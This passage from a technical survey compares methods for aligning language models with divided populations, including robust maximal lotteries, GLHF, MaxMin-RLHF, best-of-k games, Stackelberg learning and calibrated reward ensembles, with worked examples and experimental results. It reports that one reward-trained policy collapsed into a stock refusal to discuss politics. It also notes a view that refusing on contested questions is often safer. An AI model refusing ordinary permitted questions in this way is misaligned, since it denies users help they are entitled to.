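Khalaf and colleagues also define intermediate versions. Developers choose a number $\rho$, the largest fraction of the population that might belong to a different group than the data indicate. The lottery maximises the worst margin over all group shares within that limit. Setting $\rho = 0$ gives the ordinary maximal lottery, and $\rho = 1$ gives full protection. In the 90–10 population, A receives the following probabilities:

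| $\rho$ | Probability of A |
|---|---|
| 0.4 or less | 100% |
| 0.5 | 83% |
| 0.7 | 63% |
| 0.9 or more | 50% |

Up to 0.4, the second group cannot become a majority, so A never loses.

Another reason for the robust version is that small changes in group shares can greatly change a maximal lottery. In an example from the paper, English speakers prefer model 1 to models 2 and 3, and model 2 to model 3. Spanish speakers prefer model 1 to model 2, model 2 to model 3, and model 3 to model 1. Every margin is 0.6. If 51% of users are English speakers, the maximal lottery always picks model 1. If 49% are, it picks models 1 and 3 with probability 49.5% each. The fully robust lottery picks model 1 two-thirds of the time and model 2 one-third, regardless of the group shares. Its lowest win rate against any model in either group is 40%, compared with 20% for always picking model 1.

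### Dominated responses, copies and compromises

If one response has a larger margin than another against every opponent in every group, the weaker one gets zero probability, because moving its probability to the stronger response would raise the lottery's margin everywhere. A response gets 100% of the probability if it never loses to any other response in any group and beats each of them in at least one group.

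Adding inferior copies of a response also leaves the other responses' probabilities unchanged in a robust lottery. A copy is inferior if it does no better than the original against any opponent in any group, so replacing it with the original never makes the lottery perform worse. The theorem doesn't cover a paraphrase that one group likes slightly better than the original and another group likes slightly less, which is probably more common in generated text.

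Population consistency fails. In the paper's counterexample, an even mix of responses 2 and 3 is robust for each of two populations. When the two merge in equal parts, the even mix is no longer robust, because choosing response 2 with probability one third and response 3 with probability two thirds improves the worst margin from −1/2 to −1/3. Khalaf and colleagues argue that the requirement doesn't suit a worst-case criterion, because merging can change which case is worst.

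A more serious drawback is that the robust lottery can exclude a good compromise. Suppose one group ranks the responses A, C, B and another ranks them B, C, A. When a group is unanimous, the lottery's worst opponent is always that group's favourite. The lottery therefore depends only on first choices, so it gives A and B one half each and never returns C. If both groups like C almost as much as their favourite, both would be better off with C every time. In the three-group population, if the data identify all three groups, the same reasoning gives A, B and C one third each, regardless of the 40–35–25 split.

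### Tests on leaderboards

Khalaf and colleagues apply the method to choosing among finished language models. Their main dataset comes from LMArena, the leaderboard formerly called Chatbot Arena, where users compare two models' answers to their own prompts. The researchers used 37,109 votes from April to July 2025 on 23 models, grouped by prompt language: English (26,172 votes), Polish (4,842), Russian (3,530) and Chinese (2,565).

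The ordinary maximal lottery picked one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The fully robust lottery spread its probability over Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. On held-out votes, raising $\rho$ improved the win rate in the worst-served language groups and lowered it modestly in the best-served ones. The gap between win rates on the fitting data and on held-out votes shrank from about 6 percentage points at $\rho = 0$ to about 2 at $\rho = 1$. The researchers found a similar trade-off on HUMAINE, a dataset of votes with demographic information, after grouping voters by ethnicity.

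The smaller groups have little data. Twenty-three models form 253 pairs, so Chinese prompts supply about ten votes per pair, and a margin estimated from ten votes has a standard error of about 0.3. In one of the paper's strongest examples of disagreement, Gemini 2.0 Flash beats Claude Opus 4 on Chinese, Polish and Russian prompts but loses to it on English ones. The Chinese result is based on five votes. Small samples produce extreme margins by chance, and a worst-case rule gives weight to those margins. The gains on held-back votes suggest that the disagreement is partly real, but they don't show that any single reversal is reliable.

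The paper also gives a formula for the $\rho$ needed to guard against sampling error in the group shares. With four groups, 37,109 votes and 95% confidence, the result is about 0.024. Choosing a much larger $\rho$ is a decision to protect small groups or to prepare for a different mix of users, which statistics alone cannot justify.

### What training on this objective would involve

To train a policy towards a robust lottery, developers would replace the list of models with the possible responses to a prompt. They would need either a separate preference model for each group or one model that takes the group as an input, so they would have to record every annotator's group. They wouldn't need to know users' groups, since everyone would face the same lottery.

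Ordinary self-play would no longer work, because a policy playing against itself ties in every group and never faces the opponent that does best against it in a particular group. The adversary has to choose a group as well as a response. In the two-group example, it would present A to the first group half the time and B to the second group the other half. Training would need at least one extra opponent that can adapt to each group.

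*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) describes an algorithm that could be adapted to train lotteries that protect subgroups. The algorithm draws a comparison from a random group, multiplies that group's weight by the exponential of its training loss, and scales the policy's update by the weight, so groups that the policy fits badly gain influence. Because the loss measures fit to recorded comparisons, developers would have to replace it with the group's margin against its toughest opponent.

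They would also have to decide whether to find the worst group for each prompt or after averaging over prompts. Averaging first would let a group get poor answers on the subject it cares about most, as long as it got good answers on others.

### A different lottery for each user

A single shared lottery has to split its probability between groups with opposite tastes. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, instead let the policy depend on which groups the user belongs to. They point out that chatbots with user accounts already hold information about users, such as custom instructions and saved memories.

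The benchmark for each group is the single lottery that gives its members the highest average utility. With enough comparisons, the ratio of this benchmark utility to the average utility the group receives is at most $R_\beta$, for all groups at once. Gölz and colleagues proved the same bound, about 2.53 at $\beta = 5$, for the population as a whole. If a group's members share a favourite that the policy is allowed to return with certainty, the group's ratio approaches 1. If membership reveals nothing about preferences, no method can guarantee a ratio below $R_\beta$.

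When groups don't overlap, developers can run Nash learning separately on each. Overlap makes this harder, because a woman over 45 belongs to two groups but receives one lottery. Treating every combination of $K$ groups separately could create $2^K$ learning problems with little data each. The paper's algorithm, Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF), works as follows:

1. It keeps one lottery and one weight per group.
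2. When a user arrives, it averages the lotteries of that user's groups according to their weights.
3. The user compares two responses, and the algorithm updates the lottery and weight of every group the user belongs to.
4. The final policy averages the policies from all rounds.

The number of comparisons needed grows only logarithmically with the number of groups, but it is inversely proportional to the smallest group's share of users. If that group makes up 1% of users, about ten times as many comparisons are needed in total as if it makes up 10%. Unlike the robust lottery, GLHF requires information about each user's groups after deployment as well as in training.

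Brodkey and colleagues tested GLHF on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, and on ratings that Claude Haiku 4.5 gave to six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" while imitating 16 kinds of person. They used the ratings to simulate one comparison per person and used held-back ratings as utilities. The table shows the ratio of benchmark to delivered utility in the worst-served group, where lower is better.

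| Method | Coffee | Sky answers |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF with groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| GLHF without groups | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| equal probabilities, no training | 1.12 | 1.74 |

In the coffee study, the two methods that learned a single lottery for everyone served the worst-off group less well than equal probabilities did. They raised average utility by following the majority, which left several subgroups worse off. GLHF's advantage over equal probabilities was only about 0.04.

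These experiments give limited support to the theory. In the main tests people always chose the response they rated higher, which makes $R_\beta$ infinite, so the theorem guarantees nothing. GLHF still did better than Nash learning at $\beta = 4$, with 1.09 against 1.27 for coffee, but even with a finite $\beta$ the samples were too small for the theorem to give a useful guarantee. For coffee drinkers aged 45 and over, its formula allows an error of about 2.6 in the margin, although no margin can exceed 1. The researchers also selected most of the groups for their disagreement with the population, which favours a method that treats groups separately. They call both studies exploratory and did not train a language model in either.

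Ma and colleagues select AI systems using equilibria that can also differ between user groups. Their method corrects for the fact that each voter compares only a few of the systems.

### Protecting the worst-off group through rewards

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, had already proposed protecting the worst-off group in language-model training, using rewards instead of margins. They fit one reward model $r_k$ per group by expectation–maximisation, which alternates between estimating the groups and refitting their rewards. Developers therefore don't need to name the groups in advance, though they need data that reveal which judgements belong together. The policy then maximises

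$$\min_k\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r_k(y)] - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The MaxMin-RLHF paper proves that a policy trained on one pooled reward must fall short of the best policy for a given group, and that the guaranteed shortfall is larger for smaller groups with more distinctive preferences. This is a fair criticism of pooling, but the proof compares the pooled policy with one made for that group alone. When two groups want opposite answers, no shared policy, including one trained with MaxMin-RLHF, can match the best policy for each group.

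In one experiment, a majority wanted film reviews to be positive and a minority wanted them to be short. A model trained on a single reward wrote positive reviews and ignored length. Chakraborty and colleagues report that their method did better in tests with GPT-2 and the 7-billion-parameter Tulu2. A review can be both positive and short, so this conflict is easier to resolve than one in which each group rejects the other's answer.

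Rewards can show when a response is a good compromise. If each group values its favourite at 1, C at 0.9 and the remaining response at 0, MaxMin-RLHF without a penalty always returns C, whereas the robust lottery never does. But MaxMin-RLHF has to compare scores across groups, and pairwise comparisons determine Bradley–Terry scores only up to an added constant. Suppose there are two responses, and each group values its own favourite at 1 and the other at 0. The policy then returns each response half the time. Adding 0.5 to both of the second group's scores leaves its preferences unchanged, but the policy now returns the first group's favourite 75% of the time because the second group seems better off. Margins avoid this problem because they measure shares of people on the same scale in every group.

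The max-min objective favours whichever group has the lowest expected reward, however small that group is. *MPO* (2025), which proposes another way to combine diverse preferences, less accurately describes the objective as favouring no particular group.

### Lotteries that everyone accepts

*Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (Choo, Goldberg and Teh, 2026) uses a minimum standard for each stakeholder instead of focusing on the worst-off group. The paper is motivated by decisions to release an AI system, which a safety team or a regulator may be able to veto. A stakeholder accepts a lottery if the expected utility it gives them meets their minimum. The algorithm proposes lotteries, receives only "accept" or "reject" in response, and ends with either a lottery that everyone accepts or a proof that none exists.

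In one of their examples, each option fails somebody's standard, but a lottery of 25%, 60% and 15% passes all three.

| Stakeholder | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Minimum | Lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| first | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| second | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.725 |
| third | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.32 |

To learn one stakeholder's standard, the algorithm queries them about each option alone, then about mixtures of an accepted and a rejected option to narrow down the proportions at which their answer changes. It does this only for stakeholders who reject the current proposal, which can avoid many queries.

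The method never compares one person's utility with another's. Its weakness is that agreement may be impossible. If two people want opposite answers and each demands at least a 60% chance of getting their own, no lottery satisfies both, while the robust lottery would still give each answer a 50% chance. Choo and colleagues regard such a failure as useful, because developers then know to improve the options instead of looking for a compromise that does not exist.

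The model assumes that stakeholders answer honestly, but a stakeholder can gain by exaggerating. Suppose two people would each accept as little as 40%, so any split between 40–60 and 60–40 is acceptable to both. If one claims to need 60% and the other answers honestly, the first gets 60%. If both claim to need 60%, the process fails because no split can satisfy both claims.

### Who chooses the groups

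In the 60–40 split, a robust lottery can give the majority's answer half the time or every time, depending on how developers group people. If the groups are the two camps, the lottery gives each answer half the time. If the groups are age bands and each one splits 60–40, the majority's answer wins in every group, so the lottery always gives that answer and the minority gets no protection. Khalaf and colleagues grouped LMArena votes by language because the dataset recorded no other identifier, so the available data can determine the grouping even though the grouping has large effects on the result.

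Full protection gives small groups disproportionate influence. In the 90–10 population, one tenth of the people decide half of the answers. If everyone receives a draw from the same lottery, 50% of users get the answer they prefer, compared with 82% under proportional shares and 90% under majority rule. If developers then recognise a third group, 1% of the population with a favourite of its own, that favourite is drawn one third of the time, even if it is a harmful answer that everyone else ranks last.

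People with unusual views therefore have a reason to seek recognition as a separate group. But dividing a group into parts with identical preferences changes nothing. A smaller $\rho$ limits the influence of small groups, but it also removes protection from any group that $\rho$ cannot turn into a decisive share of the population.

GLHF avoids part of this conflict, because a small separate group can have its own lottery without changing anyone else's. Developers still need to choose the groups carefully, because when groups overlap, a policy can satisfy a larger share of each group than of the whole population. Suppose three equally large sets of users all want A, and one named group covers the first and second sets while another covers the second and third. A policy that returns A only to the second set satisfies half of each group but only a third of all users. Brodkey and colleagues recommend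 adding a group that contains everybody if developers also want a guarantee for the whole population.

Separate lotteries have their own drawbacks. The system needs data on attributes such as age, gender or ethnicity, or has to infer them. It may also treat users according to a group whose typical views they don't share.

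## Several answers in place of a single draw

A lottery can be fair to a population and still give a particular user the wrong answer. Some recent proposals therefore give the system more than one attempt. The user may pick from several responses, ask for an improved version of the first, or get an answer from one of several models that reflect different preferences.

### Letting the user choose

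Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, judge a policy by the best of $k$ responses to the same prompt. The opponent gets one response. The policy wins if the user likes at least one of its $k$ responses as much as the opponent's, so a tie counts as a win. A policy achieves *$(k, f(k))$-robust alignment* if, on every prompt and against every opponent $\pi'$,

$$P(\pi^{\otimes k} \succeq \pi') \ge f(k),$$

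where $\pi^{\otimes k}$ stands for $k$ independent draws from $\pi$. *Asymptotic universal alignment* requires a family of policies, one for each $k$, whose guarantee $f(k)$ approaches 1 as $k$ grows.

The criterion protects minorities above a certain size. If more than $1 - f(k)$ of people like some response best, the policy must sometimes return it, because otherwise all of those people would prefer an opponent that always returned it.

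The best guarantee that holds for every population is $k/(k+1)$. To see why nothing higher is possible, suppose the list of responses is very long and every ranking is equally common. The opponent chooses a response that the policy hardly ever returns. That response is as likely as each of the policy's $k$ responses to be a random user's favourite of the $k+1$, so the opponent wins about $1/(k+1)$ of the time. Two responses can therefore guarantee 67%, five can guarantee 83%, and a guarantee of 99% takes 99 responses.

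Repeated sampling from the equilibrium of Nash learning can fall far short of this rate. In Cai and Zheng's counterexample, slightly more than half of the population prefers the first of two responses. The equilibrium always returns that response, so further draws only repeat it. In the 60–40 split, an opponent who returns the minority's answer limits the policy to a 60% win rate, however many responses the user sees.

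The counterexample depends on how one counts ties. Nash learning normally counts a tie as half a win. If ties counted as full wins for the policy, as they do in the robust-alignment criterion, the best single-draw policy for this population would return the majority's answer only 60% of the time.

### A game with k + 1 players

Cai and Zheng propose a game with $k+1$ players to reach the optimal rate. Each player submits one response and scores if a randomly chosen person strictly prefers it to all $k$ others. The game always has an equilibrium in which all players use the same policy. At most one of the $k+1$ responses can be strictly best for a given person, so by symmetry each player scores at most $1/(k+1)$ on average. No player can gain by switching, so no single response beats $k$ draws from the policy more than $1/(k+1)$ of the time. The $k$ draws therefore win at least $k/(k+1)$ of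 the time.

In the 60–40 split, let $p$ be the probability of the majority's answer. At equilibrium both answers must score equally well against $k$ draws from the policy:

$$0.6\,(1-p)^k = 0.4\,p^k, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{p}{1-p} = 1.5^{1/k}.$$

| Responses $k$ | Probability of majority's answer | Lowest win rate | General guarantee | Users who see their preferred answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
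| 1 | 60% | 76% | 50% | 52% |
| 2 | 55% | 88% | 67% | 76% |
| 3 | 53% | 94% | 75% | 88% |
| 5 | 52% | 98% | 83% | 97% |

The two answers become almost equally likely as $k$ grows. With several draws, the majority's answer is nearly certain to appear, so raising the chance of the minority's answer helps more than raising the majority's further.

For the three-group population, the equilibrium of the same game with $k = 2$ gives A 38%, B 34% and C 28%. The next table shows the lowest win rate of two draws from each target.

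| Target | 60–40 split | Three groups |
|---|---|---|
| reward maximisation | 60% | 35% |
| maximal lottery | 60% | 74% |
| random dictatorship | 86% | 80% |
| equilibrium of the three-player game | 88% | 82% |

Repeated draws from the maximal lottery help when preferences form a cycle, where the lottery already mixes answers. Random dictatorship comes close to the new equilibrium in both examples, but it isn't guaranteed to do so in general. If everybody has a different favourite and the same second choice, a few draws will almost never include the user's favourite, and an opponent who returns the shared second choice nearly always wins.

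Independent draws also waste some of the user's attention on repeated responses. In the 60–40 split with $k = 2$, the two responses are identical about half the time, while a model that always returned one of each would satisfy everyone. Cai and Zheng consider policies that produce whole lists, but with $m$ possible responses there are up to $m^k$ lists to choose from, and in standard training the model produces one response at a time.

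A policy trained for $k$ responses guarantees only $\ell/(k+1)$ if the user reads $\ell \le k$ of them. With training for five responses, a user who reads only the first has a guarantee of one sixth, compared with one half under ordinary Nash learning.

Cai and Zheng's game resembles Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization, which also trains against several opponents. But that method averages the win rates against individual opponents, so the ordinary Nash policy already solves its game. In Cai and Zheng's game, a player has to beat all the others at once, which rewards offering something the others leave out.

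Finding the equilibrium is harder than in a two-player game. For ordinary self-play, Cai and Zheng's guarantee applies to a procedure that stores all past policies, picks one at random and takes all $k$ responses from it. They also describe a two-player version, in which $k$ draws from one policy face a single draw from another. If ties are broken at random, both players can share one network, and an existing algorithm, COMAL, makes the latest policy converge to a solution with the optimal guarantee. The theorem does not specify how long this takes, and Cai and Zheng report no experiments with language models.

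The data may be a bigger obstacle. A player's score depends on how often one response is the best of $k+1$, and pairwise shares do not determine this. Kim and colleagues constructed two populations with identical win rates, but response 1 is the best of three for a third of people in one population and for two-thirds in the other. Training would need either data from people picking the best of several responses or a model of individual people's tastes. Best-of-several choices would be informative in other ways too. Cherapanamjeri and co-workers showed that best-of-three choices identify the mix of preferences almost completely under some structural assumptions, a result Halpern and colleagues describe in their survey of alignment and social choice.

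### An answer and its revision

Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, have the system answer twice, with the second answer written in view of the first. The name refers to the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who studied markets in which one firm commits to a decision before its rival. Here a *leader* policy $\pi$ returns a response $y$, and a *follower* policy $\omega$ reads $y$ and returns a response $y'$ that people should prefer to it. For a single prompt the objective is

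$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\omega}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \omega(\cdot \mid y)}\big[P(y \succ y')\big] + \tau_F\,\mathrm{KL}(\omega \,\|\, \omega_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big] - \tau_L\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where each player has its own reference policy and penalty weight. With positive penalties and a leader's reference policy that gives every response some probability, the solution is unique.

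In Nash learning, a player must guess what the opponent will return, which makes randomising useful. In a leader-follower game, the follower sees the leader's actual response, so the leader gains nothing by randomising. Without penalties, the leader can return the response with the highest win rate against its toughest competing response. Kim and colleagues' proportional policy approaches the same choice as they move it closer to majority rule.

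In the three-group population, the leader returns A, which has the best worst case. Given A, the follower returns C, which 60% of people prefer to A. If the system then feeds C back to the follower, the follower returns B. Given B, it would return A, so three responses cover the whole cycle. The table shows how many people have seen their favourite after each response.

| Method, without penalties | First response | After two | After three |
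|---|---|---|---|
| reward training (always B) | 35% | 35% | 35% |
| Nash learning (independent draws from 50%, 20%, 30%) | 35% | 55% | 69% |
| Stackelberg learning (A, then C, then B) | 40% | 65% | 100% |

Pásztor and colleagues make the same comparison for three equal groups and get 33%, 56% and 70% for Nash learning. They also object to a random first answer where users need consistency. The leader's answer is not random whenever one response has the best worst case.

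The advantage depends on the cycle. In the 60–40 split, the leader returns the majority's answer. The follower repeats it, because repeating it breaks even while offering the minority's answer would lose 60% of comparisons. The minority get the same answer however many revisions they ask for. A penalty restores some variety, as it does in Nash learning. At $\tau_F = 0.1$, with a uniform reference policy, the follower offers the minority's answer 27% of the time.

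The follower also learns what the population prefers and has no information about why a particular user asked for a revision. Someone in the second group who rejects A gets C, their second choice, before B.

### Tests of the leader and the follower

Pásztor and colleagues train one network as both leader and follower. For the follower role, they give it the prompt and the leader's response and instruct it to improve that response. They give the follower's part of the loss extra weight so that the follower adapts faster than the leader. Each prompt requires two sampled responses, as in most forms of Nash learning.

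Their main experiment used HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people rated responses on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The researchers trained a reward model for each attribute and treated the five models as annotators, counting simpler and shorter responses as better. The preference for one response over another was the share of the five models that scored the first higher. For 57% of prompts, the majority preferences among 20 sampled responses contained a cycle. These cycles come from conflicts between criteria, not between people, and the reward models were only 59% to 78% accurate.

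The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models with their method, with Nash-MD-PG and with RLOO, a reward-training algorithm. At 0.5 billion parameters, the policy trained with RLOO beat the starting model in 59% of comparisons, Nash-MD-PG in 72%, the leader in 73% and the follower in 80%. The follower's responses also beat the leader responses that it had revised, 60.5% of the time. Larger models gave a weaker result against Nash-MD-PG:

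| Model size | Leader's win rate against Nash-MD-PG | Follower's win rate against Nash-MD-PG |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 50.3% | 59.4% |
| 1.5 billion | 37.7% | 51.1% |
| 3 billion | 36.2% | 49.3% |

At the two larger model sizes, Stackelberg learning needed a second response to match a single response from Nash-MD-PG, even though it trained for 2,000 steps and Nash-MD-PG for 1,500. Pásztor and colleagues note that the 3-billion-parameter leader was still improving when training stopped.

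Revising seems to be a separate skill. When the researchers gave the same instruction to the other small models, Nash-MD-PG improved its own answers only 49% of the time and RLOO 40%. The trained follower improved Nash-MD-PG's answers 60% of the time, although it had practised only on its own answers.

Another test gave every method the same number of responses, $N$. For each attribute, the researchers compared the best of each method's $N$ responses with the best of $N$ from the untrained 0.5-billion-parameter model.

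| Responses $N$ | RLOO | Nash-MD-PG | Stackelberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 73% | 74% |
| 2 | 46% | 72% | 77% |
| 5 | 34% | 72% | 76% |

The reward-trained policy had collapsed to a stock apology for not discussing politics, so sampling more answers from it did not help, while more samples from the untrained model kept yielding better answers. This comparison is the best evidence for the follower because every method gets the same number of attempts. The gains were in coherence, correctness and helpfulness, while the advantage on simplicity fell from 71% to 59%.

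The largest run started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had received only instruction tuning. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 9% to 35% for the leader and 45% for the follower, while the same model trained with DPO scored 33%. Without the correction for length, DPO scored higher than the follower, 40% to 34%. On IFEval, which checks whether answers obey precise instructions, the leader scored 72%, the starting model 67% and the follower 62%, so revising an answer can evidently make a judge more likely to prefer it while making it follow the user's instructions less closely.

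### Reward models that vote like the population

The third approach keeps reward training but uses several rewards. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, train an ensemble of $J$ reward models with weights $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_J$ that add up to one. Each model votes for the response it scores higher, so the ensemble predicts that the share preferring $y$ to $y'$ is

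$$\hat P(y \succ y') = \sum_{j=1}^{J} \alpha_j\,\mathbf{1}\big[r_j(y) > r_j(y')\big],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The ensemble is *$\varepsilon$-pairwise calibrated* if the average squared difference between the predicted and true shares is at most $\varepsilon$, over prompts and pairs of responses drawn from a base policy.

Two reward models with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 are perfectly calibrated for the 60–40 split. For the three-group population, three reward models, one for each group's ranking, reproduce every share, because several transitive rankings can produce a cycle when combined.

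A small ensemble is enough for approximate calibration. Suppose we draw $J$ people at random and give each person's reward equal weight. If a share $p$ of the population prefers $y$ to $y'$, the sample's share has an expected squared error of $p(1-p)/J$, which is at most $1/(4J)$. Some ensemble must do at least as well as this average, so $1/(4\varepsilon)$ rewards suffice for a mean squared error of $\varepsilon$. For a typical error of ten percentage points, $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 and 25 rewards are enough. As in an opinion poll, this number does not depend on the size of the population, nor does it depend on the number of prompts or responses.

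The argument shows that a good ensemble exists without saying how to find it, because developers never observe people's complete rewards. Halpern and colleagues prove that finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is NP-hard even for one prompt with a known list of responses and known shares. They therefore build an approximate one step by step:

1. Fit a reward model to the observed vote shares.
2. Subtract the ensemble's predictions from those shares.
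3. Train another reward model on the differences, choose new weights for all the models, and repeat from step 2.

In the 60–40 split, the first model gives the majority's answer, so the ensemble predicts 100% support for that answer. The difference of −0.4 between actual and predicted support pushes the second model towards the minority's answer, and the best weights for the two models are then 0.6 and 0.4.

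The researchers also worried that an ensemble might contain a model with extreme tastes. They prove that one can remove models that disagree with the population unusually often while keeping some calibration. The guarantee is weak when people disagree a lot. One version of the theorem lets outliers hold up to half the total weight. If the majority on each pair averages 74%, as in HelpSteer2, this version applies only to models that disagree with a random person in more than 78% of comparisons.

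The experiments fitted ensembles of eight models, based on Llama-3-8B, to four datasets with several judgements per pair. Three of the datasets had human judges, averaging between 3.5 and 7.6 per pair, and the fourth used scores from ten models. On prompts held back from training, ensembles of two to four reward models had a lower error than any single model limited to yes-or-no votes could achieve, and the gains tapered off at around six models. That benchmark is easy to beat in a divided population, because a single yes-or-no vote on a 60–40 split has a squared error of at least 0.16, whereas a Bradley–Terry model can predict 60% for that pair exactly. The ensemble's real advantage over Bradley–Terry is that it can represent patterns such as cycles, but the experiments did not isolate this effect.

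Halpern and colleagues also had the reward models rank 100 responses to each of 50 prompts. The rankings differed, though they differed least for Reddit summaries. The researchers used these rankings as a stand-in for training a separate policy on each reward, so nobody has yet compared the answers of a full set of trained policies with the population's preferences.

### From an ensemble to a lottery

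Developers can turn the ensemble into a lottery by training one policy per reward and drawing a policy according to the weights. Without a penalty, the user gets the response that scores highest under the drawn policy's reward. This is random dictatorship with the rewards as a small set of artificial voters, and it raises the same questions about settling answers by lot. In the three-group population, any perfectly calibrated ensemble returns A, B and C with probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%, because the win rates in that population happen to determine the first choices.

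Pairwise preferences usually don't determine the share of first choices. An ensemble that copied the rankings of either of Kim and colleagues' two populations would be perfectly calibrated for both, yet the two ensembles would produce different lotteries. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that matching pairwise preferences does not guarantee the right share of first choices, and that guaranteeing it would require better data, such as rankings.

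Suppose a user asks two related questions that each divide people 60–40. A system that runs a separate lottery for each prompt may answer them from opposite camps. Drawing one policy at the start of the conversation and keeping it has the advantage that a single reward guides both answers. But calibration is checked one prompt at a time, so it doesn't constrain which views go together. An ensemble could pair the majority's answer to one question with the minority's answer to the other and still match both splits, even if no real person holds that combination.

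The ensemble can also serve users without a random draw. Halpern and colleagues suggest showing one answer from every policy, merging the answers into a single statement, or choosing the policy that best matches a user's stated preference. For highly contested questions, they think a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than any of these.

### Costs for users, annotators and developers

| | Best of $k$ responses | Leader and follower | Calibrated ensemble |
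|---|---|---|---|
| User | reads $k$ responses and picks one | reads one revised answer, or asks for more | reads one answer, or one per policy |
| Data | choices among $k+1$ responses by the same person | population preference | several judgements per pair, without names |
| Training | one policy, $k+1$ responses per prompt | one policy, two responses per prompt | $J$ reward models and $J$ policies |
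| Each request | $k$ responses, in parallel | two or more responses, in sequence | one response, with $J$ policies available |

Stackelberg learning is the easiest to add to an existing system, since it needs only a preference model and one network. Its run with an 8-billion-parameter model took about 1,300 hours of processor time on Nvidia's GH200 chips. The ensemble takes more computation to train and more space to store, and many preference datasets are unsuitable for it because they reduce several judgements to one majority label.

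The methods differ most clearly when each may show two answers to the 60–40 population. Without penalties, the leader and follower both return the majority's answer, so 60% of users see the answer they prefer. Two draws from the equilibrium of the three-player game raise this to 76%. With one answer from each policy in a calibrated pair, all users see the answer they prefer, provided training has produced the two policies the theory describes.

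When a system offers several answers, the user or an automatic selector has to choose among them. Cai and Zheng note that users may not want to read a long list and that an automatic selector can make mistakes. In the 60–40 split, a selector choosing between the two answers must pick the one the user prefers more than 60% of the time to satisfy more people than a system that always returns the majority's answer.
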